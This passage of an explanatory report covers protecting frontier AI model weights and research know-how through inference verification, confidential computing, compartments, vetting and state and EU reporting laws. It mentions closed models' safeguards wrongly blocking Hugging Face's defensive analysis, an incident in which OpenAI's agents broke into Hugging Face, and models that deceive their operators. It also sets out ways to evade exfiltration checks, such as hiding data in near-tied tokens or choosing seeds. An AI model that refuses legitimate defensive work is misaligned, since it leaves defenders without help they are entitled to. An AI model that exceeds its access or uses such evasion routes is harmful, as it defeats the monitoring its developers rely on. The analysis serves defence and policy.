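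Even honest answers don't always match. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the chips are processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the software picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times. At about 95 per cent of the points in the text, all the answers that were identical up to that point had the same next token. Nearly all the other points had two different next tokens. When the researchers ran a Llama model on their own computers, 99.8 per cent of the points had only one next token.

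The verification server therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly have produced and flags the others. To avoid being flagged, a thief can hide data only in the choice between acceptable tokens. Choosing between two acceptable tokens conveys one bit. Suppose that 2 per cent of positions allow two tokens, which is roughly what the researchers found, and the rest allow only one. An answer of 1,000 tokens can then hide at most 20 bits. Without this check, a thief who could send any of 100,000 tokens at every position could fit about 16,600 bits into the same answer.

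Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of an answer's capacity without being flagged, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. If a service sends out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days rather than about one.

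The researchers calculated that figure as an upper limit on what could leak unnoticed, and did not test it by staging thefts. The factor of 200 also assumes a thief who would otherwise fill every answer with stolen data, which even a simple filter would notice. A thief who already uses only a tenth of each answer, as in the earlier table, would be slowed about 20-fold. For a service that sends only text, stealing the compressed weights would still take about ten years instead of six months.

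The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent and its introduction as 0.01 per cent. This rate applies to single tokens. If false alarms are independent, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at a rate of 0.01 per cent, and more than 99 per cent would at a rate of 1 per cent. At either rate, a developer would need to look for accounts or machines with unusually many flagged tokens rather than investigate each flagged token.

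The verification server would only have to check a random sample of answers. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But an intruder who controls 10,000 servers could send a small piece of the weights file from each and finish before anyone reads the first alarm. To prevent this, the developer can hold back each answer until the verification server has approved it, although customers would then wait longer.

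The method assumes that the gateway records every message correctly and that the intruder cannot change the records, take over the verification server, predict which answers it will check, or choose the seeds. An intruder who could try many seeds might find one that makes the model itself write a coded message, and every token would then pass. The method does not cover signals in the timing of answers or physical theft.

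The verification server is easier to protect than the servers it checks, because it can be slow and nearly isolated, and has little to send out except its verdicts. Rinberg and colleagues leave open whether a thief could write prompts that produce many more near-ties. Their experiments also don't cover speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a large model by having a smaller one draft the text.

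### Keeping the weights encrypted while they are in use

Confidential computing is meant to keep an intruder from reading the weights at all, whereas output limits and checks are for an intruder who can already read them. Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt a model's weights into memory to run the model. Anyone who controls the server can then copy them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside an isolated area called a trusted execution environment and keeps them encrypted or inaccessible to everything else on the machine, so even the cloud company's administrators can't read them.

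A machine has to prove what software it is running before it receives the key that decrypts the weights. In this process, called attestation, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software in its protected area and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The developer's key server checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a version the developer has approved. If both checks pass, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected area can read. If an intruder has altered the software, the fingerprint won't match and the machine gets no key.

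Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws, so an approved program with a bug could still leak the weights. Researchers have also defeated the hardware's protections. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted secret signing keys from Intel processors, which would have let an attacker's machine pass as a protected one. Intel issued fixes. In October 2025 another attack, TEE.fail, extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail also showed that stolen signing keys could defeat NVIDIA's protection for AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is a greater worry for a model in somebody else's data centre than for one in a guarded building.

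*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists and leaders, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among measures to improve AI security. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models that serve customers. But Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. Chips from different makers have no common attestation standard, and companies don't yet know how best to investigate an incident when they can't look inside the protected area.

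Most of the work so far also concerns finished models. If only the finished model has this protection, a thief can instead take an intermediate copy left over from training, which may have the same fault.

### A sealed device for the weights

Gekker and colleagues doubt that trusted execution environments could withstand a sustained attack by a leading state. Even the best set-ups depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The proposed alternative is a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. RAND recommended research into this kind of device in 2024.

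The module would have no operating system and could not run arbitrary programs. It would accept a prompt, return an answer and do very little else. The weights would sit in memory that can be written only once, with no electrical path from that memory to the outside. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its contents. Because the module would be much simpler than an ordinary AI server, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work.

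Nobody has built a tamper-resistant module for a frontier model. Today's devices for guarding secret keys contain fairly simple chips, but this module would need a powerful AI accelerator inside its sealed case, with enough cooling and fast enough connections to be useful. The main American standard for tamper-resistant devices was not written with attacks by leading states in mind. Firms that work on such protection estimate that developing it would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years away. Its designers also have to find a secure way to update it and decide who should hold the keys.

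The hardest problem is that a useful device has to give answers, and these reveal something about the model. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key-guarding device can safely perform, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how much a model's answers reveal. Someone could also use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. Gekker and colleagues consider this an open problem for many uses. A model held back from public use is easier to protect, since only a few researchers would query it.

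### What still works after a theft

Once a thief has a readable copy of the weights, none of these measures can stop the thief from running it. Encryption ties the weights to particular hardware only while every readable copy stays inside that hardware.

Encryption still works if the thief took only the encrypted file. The stolen copy will still open with the old key, so the developer should re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every trace of the old one. An output limit can leave a thief with only part of a file, which Brown and colleagues assume is worth far less than the whole. Records kept for inference verification could then help the developer estimate how much was taken, and through which accounts.

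Once a thief has a complete, readable copy, only the watermark is still useful. If the stolen file turns up, the watermark can show when and where the developer made that copy, which helps the developer find the weakness the thief used and may provide evidence for a court. But the developer needs the file to read the watermark, and a state that runs its copy in secret is unlikely to share it.

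## Protecting code and research know-how

Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect source code. A training program of 50,000 lines might take up 2 megabytes, which a thief could send in 16 seconds over a connection that would take 93 days to send a terabyte of model weights. A research insight can be even smaller. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

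### Why know-how is hard to guard

A developer can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers need its know-how wherever they work, so that know-how also ends up on laptops, in chat threads and on slides for executives.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its complexity, how many people need it, where it exists and how much outsiders can infer from the product. A complex data pipeline that five engineers maintain is fairly easy to protect, unlike a one-line training trick that every team uses. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, its rivals know that the approach works, whatever else the company keeps secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most valuable insights are the hardest to steal.

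A company's own AI tools can also leak its secrets. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show an employee lines from a project they don't have permission to open. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and secret keys from private projects.

### The 44 routes

A study published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026 draws on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed remotely. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could use a given route and whether defences would work against it. The researchers converted the answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets of scores to find security levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts individually.

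A high feasibility score therefore means most of the experts thought a route was possible, not that it would usually succeed. The study doesn't include the full scores, so readers can't check how close the judgements were.

The 44 routes fall into the same nine categories as RAND's 38 routes to weights, and include all 38. The six new ones are:

- learning secrets from former employees;
- drawing them out of current employees in casual conversation;
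- watching or listening from outside the building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

A thief can steal a research insight just by glimpsing a screen, though a glimpse is at best a first step towards stealing model weights. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers saw sensitive information in 91 per cent of their attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, including a bag of crisps, that vibrated as people talked.

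The experts thought even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These routes work mainly because defenders make mistakes. In December 2022, for example, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI, with a malicious copy that extracted data from infected computers.

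The experts worried most about attackers getting information through people, which they rated highly feasible for every class of attacker. That rating is plausible, since anyone can strike up a conversation at a conference. But an amateur may not recognise a valuable answer, and could rarely do much with it except sell it.

### Five levels for insights

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five classes of attacker, as SL1 to SL5 do for weights. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

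| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders, no internal test models open to the internet, confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Very small |
| ISL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted disks, need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Small |
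| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, background checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices or USB drives | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, soundproof rooms, travel approval, searches at the exit | Severe |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Separate buildings and suppliers for top compartments, security clearances, no remote work, perhaps housing on site | Extreme |

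A company might choose different security levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

One measure at ISL4 is the canary trap, in which the company gives different teams slightly different versions of a sensitive document, such as a training recipe. If one version turns up outside, the differences show which team leaked it. The company must also make sure that nobody trains an important model with an altered recipe.

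### How compartments work

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that needs far less computing than its competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on the company's training data, needs to know how the recipe performs with different mixes of data.

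Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's password, can still open the recipe.

At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The team head sends a summary of how the results vary with the data, because Chen doesn't need the recipe itself.

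At ISL3 each team's compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its work. If another team needs a summary of the training team's work, someone on the training team writes it, and the person in charge of the compartment authorises the transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert if the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. A spy who asked one team after another for summaries would leave a conspicuous record of requests and alerts.

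At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and a hidden mark in Chen's copy of the summary identifies it as hers. Her computer also tracks any documents she bases on the summary and restricts where she can send them.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on training. She sends her question through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical material. Two researchers in a separate building write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device.

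Compartments protect a company's full set of methods better than they protect any single method. Suppose that 1,000 people work on the methods and that each has an independent one-in-200 chance of spying for the same state. If everyone knows everything, the state has a 99 per cent chance of getting all the methods. If the company divides the staff into five compartments of 200, each knowing a different part, each compartment still has a 63 per cent chance of containing a spy, but the chance that all five do is only about 10 per cent. Compartments therefore help a lot if a thief needs all the methods, but much less if one compact idea is enough.

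### What compartments cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect securing insights to conflict with productivity more than securing weights does, because it restricts conversations and documents as well as access to a file. They don't estimate how much speed would be lost. Suppose Chen needs ten answers during a project, each question depends on the previous answer, and each answer takes three working days at ISL5. Chen would then wait six weeks in total for answers.

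A summary may also omit the detail that would have given Chen a better idea. Researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which is difficult when nobody is allowed to work in more than one top compartment. This restriction could also harm safety, because a fault might be visible only to someone who knows both a model's training data and how the company trained it.

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about expensive physical protection such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence thought it essential for defending against states.

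They also argued about measures that would slow research. Both sides generally agreed that strict security would be disruptive and that it was needed to stop strong attackers, but they disagreed about whether the insights were worth that much disruption. Security specialists are not especially well placed to judge this, and the study lists only one of its 20 participants under AI research.

### Staff who leave for competitors

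A search at the exit can find a hard drive, but employees still leave with what they remember. They might later sell a secret, use it to impress a new employer or mention it without realising it was secret. They also know which approaches failed, and advising a new employer against one of them may save it months of work without describing any secret technique.

When someone leaves a company at ISL2, the company promptly cancels their access, recovers its devices, confirms that they have returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their obligations. These steps make it harder to leave with files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, but do little to stop people from taking what they remember. Compartments reduce that risk more, because they limit what each person learns.

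American law protects a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals it or breaks a duty of confidence, and prosecutors can charge a thief. But anyone may use an idea they discover independently or work out from a product they obtained lawfully. Employees can also take their general skills and experience to another job, and it is hard to separate skill at training models from knowledge of a secret training method. Theft is also hard to prove when someone remembers an idea instead of copying a file, because only copying usually leaves a record.

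Some employers use non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a rival for a set period after they leave. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, refuses to enforce nearly all of them. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can restrain someone who threatens to disclose a secret, but can't keep them out of a job merely because of what they know. English courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable, and some secrets could become obsolete during a year away. But courts can't undo a disclosure once a rival has learned the secret, and a foreign intelligence service can ignore their rulings.

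### Vetting and its fairness

Vetting becomes more intrusive at each level. At ISL3 the company checks the backgrounds of people it hires for sensitive jobs. At ISL4 staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the company may analyse their travel and the content of their messages. ISL5 restricts certain insights to people with a security clearance from a single country, which excludes most foreign staff.

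A researcher's ties abroad can matter for security, since a government can threaten relatives who live under its control. But nationality is a crude guide. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are foreign, that there are five spies on average, and that a foreign researcher is four times as likely as a citizen to be one. Excluding all the foreigners would remove about three spies and 297 innocent people, and there would still be an 84 per cent chance that at least one of the remaining 700 was a spy. Limiting access to 20 people, regardless of nationality, would reduce that chance to about 10 per cent, as in the earlier example.

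American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and often because of their citizenship, with exceptions for jobs that require a security clearance. A private company therefore can't simply adopt the ISL5 rule on its own, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the company might need the government's help.

Governments have also misjudged whom to suspect. The US Department of Justice ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese descent unfairly. Prosecutors had already dropped several cases against academics. Unfair vetting can weaken security, because a researcher who leaves for a rival in protest takes their know-how with them.

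### What leaked ideas are worth

Yudkowsky claimed in 2017 that leaked ideas would save nine tenths of the labour of building an AGI. This is compatible with RAND's point that a thief also needs computing power, data and engineers, because a recipient who saves that labour still has to pay for the training run.

Stolen insights can also reduce that bill. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a group that is two years behind and steals everything discovered since then would need only an eighth as much computing. Cutting the requirement to a tenth would take about 27 months of insights. The real saving would probably be smaller, because much of the past improvement came from published research that the group could have used anyway. Even an eighth of a $1 billion training run is $125 million, which only a state, a large company or a very rich group could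 afford.

RAND cites DeepSeek as an example of how good ideas can make up for scarce computing power. Two of its models reportedly rivalled leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek put the computing cost of one final training run at $5.6 million. But that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

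RAND's point applies less to insights that improve a finished model. Better fine-tuning methods and harnesses are fairly cheap to use, so a small team could apply them to an open-weight model whose developer has already paid for the computing and data. Yudkowsky's fear of a careless group is most plausible for these insights, although the danger depends on how capable the open-weight model is. For methods of training new models, the main worry is a careless state or large company.

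Leaked ideas can also improve alignment, so they wouldn't necessarily produce a system that nobody could align, as Yudkowsky claimed they would. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models both more useful and better aligned, so a group that stole it early would have gained some of both benefits.

Keeping an insight secret also stops being useful once somebody else discovers it, which may take weeks or years. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky doubts that even a handful of coordinated projects could stop somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". A three-month delay would hardly justify the years of preparation that ISL4 or ISL5 can require, but two years might give a careful developer time to repair a system it had held back.

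## What the rules require, and the objections to secrecy

RAND's security levels are recommendations with no legal force. The binding rules that mention model weights come mainly from the European Union and three American states. They differ most on whether a developer must report a theft.

| Rule | Does it mention weights? | Standard of protection | Who checks | Must the developer report a theft? |
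|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes | Enough to stop insiders and well-funded criminals | The EU's AI Office | Yes, within five days |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if unreleased | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises | The state's Attorney General | Only if the theft leads to death or injury, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, if unreleased | As in California | A new state office and the Attorney General | Only if the theft leads to death or injury, within 72 hours |
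| Illinois's SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, if unreleased | The developer's own framework | Independent auditors (from 2028) and the Attorney General | Only if it counts as a "critical safety incident" |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance another way. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of what the EU expects. Most of the leading American developers signed that chapter, though Meta refused.

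The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to state which attackers it means to stop, including at least insiders and outside criminals. The code defines these criminals in almost the same terms as RAND's class OC3, so its minimum is close to SL3. A company must include foreign states only if it expects them to attack. Even this minimum is demanding, since outside estimates from 2024 and 2025 put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3.

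The code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as a register of every device that holds a copy, encryption, limits on output and background checks. A company can substitute its own measures if they achieve the same objectives. It needs regular outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the company makes that judgment itself.

The duty to protect a model ends when the developer publishes its weights or securely deletes them. Deletion deserves more attention than it gets, because a developer that has given up on a flawed system can make theft impossible by erasing every copy. But the developer then loses the chance to study the flaw.

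A signatory must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it, even if nobody has been hurt. The first report includes the company's recommendations for the authorities, and the company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. It is unclear when that would be, because a company can fix the security flaw the thief used and still be unable to recover the stolen copy.

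The code is weakest for unreleased models, which matter most here. A company sends the AI Office its detailed account of a model's security by the time the model goes on sale, so a model that is never sold may never have one. The AI Act's duties also apply to models on the European market, and it is unclear how far they cover a model that an American company keeps to itself.

The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling them from the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would not affect a stolen copy. The Commission may also lack the capacity to enforce the duties. In a statement that the Institute reprints with the code, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

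### Three state laws

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

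The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that published a framework for reaching SL2 and followed it would apparently comply, while a company that promised SL4 and fell short could face a penalty. This rewards modest or vague promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

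California requires a developer to report a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it quietly for research, the developer would not have to tell the state. If the stolen copy was later involved in someone's death, the developer would not know it had to report the theft until it learned of the connection. Employees responsible for handling safety incidents may tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public without waiting for an injury, and the law forbids the developer to retaliate.

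New York's law originally went further. An earlier text published by the New York State Senate counted the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident whenever it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced this with California's wording, including the condition about injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but it covers theft only when that condition is met, and a successful spy would avoid causing injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

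The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write its own rules, including further reporting requirements, so it might be able to restore a duty to report thefts. It could also set a real standard if legislators tell it to. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would require minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

Illinois requires outside audits, which the other two states do not. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers there must have independent audits from 2028, and that their frameworks must also cover unreleased weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains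 that the auditors test whether a company complies with the law's framework requirements. They might catch a company that lets researchers keep weights on laptops against its own rules, but they would not necessarily object if the rules themselves were too weak to stop a spy.

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law generally follows those of California and New York, so it too may well not require developers to report a theft that hurts nobody.

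### Short-lived federal rules

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the federal government who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

A week before that, the Commerce Department had issued a rule that put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies would have needed a licence to send them to most countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would have done little against theft, because thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. It would mainly have influenced where companies store their models abroad and how well they guard them there.

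The remaining rules cover only some developers. The defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, which would bind companies through their contracts. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule doesn't apply to privately held developers.

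The state laws may not last either. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul first signed the RAISE Act a week after Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, while Congress was struggling to agree on federal standards. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, but California's statute doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law, so a weak federal law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

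### What to do once a theft is known

Every reporting deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of the theft, which could be more than a year after it happened. The SolarWinds intrusion went undetected for that long. A developer that finds out within days could act before the recipient gets the system running, which might take weeks.

The developer's own government is the obvious one to tell first. An intelligence agency may be able to work out who has the file and whether they have passed it on, which the developer can't easily do. The right response depends on who has it, since a single state that keeps its copy secret calls for a different response than a criminal group looking for buyers. OpenAI decided not to tell the FBI about its 2023 intrusion based on a judgement about the hacker that an intelligence agency is better placed to make.

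Other developers need to know how the thief got in, because if it was through a flaw in shared software or a corrupted supplier, the thief can use the same route against them. They don't need to know which model the thief took, so the victim can share the technical details without revealing much to its competitors. The victim still has a commercial reason to say nothing, since customers may leave and rivals may learn that it has lost its lead. A legal duty to report helps because it no longer leaves the victim free to stay silent.

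Cloud companies can refuse to serve anyone they suspect of having the stolen weights, but like export controls, this works mainly against large operations. They could also search their disks for the stolen file, but changing a single number in the weights defeats a simple comparison of file fingerprints. If the thief rents servers with confidential computing, the hardware that protects honest developers also stops the cloud company from searching at all.

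The developer can also help defenders find software flaws before the thief does, for example by using its own copy of the stolen model, which will find many of the same flaws as the thief's copy. A developer that doesn't trust the model would have to watch it closely.

### Whether to tell the recipient what is wrong

A developer that knows its stolen system has a dangerous fault might want to warn whoever has the system. But the warning may enable them to repair the fault, which would give them a working system.

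An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a recipient who gets no warning has a 60 per cent chance of running the system, and running it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disastrous accident. A warning lowers the chance that the recipient runs it to 40 per cent. If the developer also explains how to repair the fault, running the system has only a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, but the recipient is 90 per cent likely to run it. The last three columns add the chance that a recipient who runs the system deliberately uses it to cause a disaster, and give the total chance of an accidental or deliberate disaster.

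| What the developer shares | Total if misuse is 1% likely | Total if misuse is 5% likely | Total if misuse is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| A warning | 4.4% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| A warning and the repair | 2.7% | 6.3% | 19.8% |

On these numbers, a warning is always better than silence, and the repair is worth sharing only if the chance of deliberate misuse is below about 4.4 per cent. The developer should therefore help a careless recipient more than a malicious one, though it may have no idea which it is dealing with.

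Even the warning could backfire. Telling a thief that the model deceives its operators gives them little to use, but telling them that it designs pathogens too well to release advertises a dangerous capability. A hostile government may also suspect a trick, especially if the warning comes with a file that supposedly repairs the fault. The safest warning probably describes the behaviour and how often it occurred, in enough detail that the recipient can check their own copy for it instead of having to trust the developer.

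Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal. American officials had debated whether to share the devices that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code, but decided against it, partly because the devices would reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistan feared that the devices might contain a hidden off switch. The United States instead gave more ordinary help, such as training and equipment for guarding sites. An AI developer could similarly share general methods for testing and monitoring while withholding anything that would make the stolen system more capable.

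The law does little to encourage developers to publish a warning to thieves before a theft, and a developer could comply fully without giving one. California and New York require a public report when a developer releases a model, but not when it withholds one. Large developers must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

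### The case against secrecy

Strong security has costs beyond slower research, and some critics think these costs are larger than the danger it prevents.

One objection is that secrecy hides bad practice. Companies already reveal little about how they supervise themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve companies scored zero for any mention of internal audit in their safety frameworks, and that the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. If a company can cite security to avoid every awkward question, outsiders learn even less. California and New York let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but developers must describe what they removed and why.

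However, most of what the critics want to know would not help a thief. A company can say who has the power to stop a release, or whether anyone audits its safety team, without making its weights easier to steal. An outside auditor can test how well the weights are protected without holding a copy, by inspecting the access records and trying to extract the weights under supervision. The EU code offers a workable pattern for tests of the model itself. Independent evaluators get deep access to the system, including versions with the fewest safeguards, but they must have adequate security of their own.

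Giving auditors deep access does increase the number of people who can reach the weights. If 20 employees have access and each has a one-in-200 chance of being a spy, adding ten auditors with the same access and the same odds raises the chance of at least one spy from 10 to 14 per cent. If copying the weights takes two people's approval, the relevant figure is the chance of at least two spies, which rises from 0.4 to 1 per cent. That increase seems acceptable in return for independent scrutiny, and auditors who work through a hardened interface would add less risk.

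The reply is less convincing for research know-how. At the highest insight security levels, a company hides who works on what, even from its own staff. An auditor who wants to check whether a training method causes deception has to learn the method, and will still know it after the audit. Compartments also weaken whistleblowing, since an employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. California and Illinois require large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, while New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers.

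Another objection is that secrecy deprives defenders of capable models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open-weight models. According to CBS News, they argued that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents supports this argument. The company wanted to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

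Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Anthropic has found and banned accounts that were using Claude in ways that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. It could not have done this if those users had been running their own copies. Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run.

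The Hugging Face episode shows that defenders need access to models that don't refuse excessively, but they don't need the weights for that. A developer could vet security teams in advance and give them a less restricted service. This has to work at short notice, because a company under attack can't wait a month for approval, and small organisations may never get to the front of the queue. Until it does, open-weight models are a useful fallback. This need for access doesn't justify guarding a withheld system less carefully, because defenders don't benefit from relying on a model that its own developer doesn't trust.

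### One project or several

Critics worry most that secrecy concentrates power. Few organisations could reach SL5, so a strict requirement could leave the best systems with a handful of companies or a single state project. Some people would welcome a single project because thieves would have only one target.

A single project seems, at first sight, less likely to have its model stolen than several companies are. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and their chances of losing the weights this year are 10, 20 and 60 per cent. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71 per cent. A single project with average security would have a 30 per cent chance. All the spies who had targeted the three companies would now target that project, but even if this raised its risk to 50 per cent, it would still be safer than the three together.

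Most of that difference comes from the weakest company. If its risk of theft fell to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 71 to 42 per cent without any merger. The result also depends on the models being equally capable. If only the best-guarded company has a system dangerous enough to worry about, the chance of that system being stolen is 10 per cent, and moving it into a merged project with average security would triple the risk. A merger would also share the leading company's know-how with a much larger staff, any of whom could be a spy.

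Besides affecting security, a single project would remove the unilateralist's curse among domestic developers. It would also remove the pressure to race, unless its leaders felt threatened by a foreign rival. But if those leaders were reckless, no domestic rival would have a comparable system for checking their claims, and staff who resigned in protest would have nowhere else to do the same work.

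A government project would also escape most of the rules described above. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and New York's law covers only nongovernmental organisations. Whoever directed such a project would control the most capable AI in the country. Good security would make that control harder to oversee, because the measures that keep out a foreign spy also keep out a journalist or a legislator. Theft would be a poor check on this power, because a stolen copy goes to a rival government or a criminal group, and neither is likely to use it on the public's behalf.

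Forethought leans against a single project because of this concentration of power. People who think a flawed system could kill everyone tend to favor fewer projects, while people who fear a dictatorship favor several. The two groups can therefore disagree about the merger even if they agree on every number in the theft calculation.

Common security standards would provide part of the benefit of merging the companies, at less risk. Governments could require every developer of a dangerous model to reach the same level of security, or build secure facilities in which several companies keep their own models under their own keys. A shared building would be a tempting target, and whoever ran it could shut its tenants out, so separate sites under one standard look safer. Governments can also tighten or relax a standard as they learn more. To undo a merger, they would have to break up a project that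 by then had the best AI in the country and strong reasons to resist.
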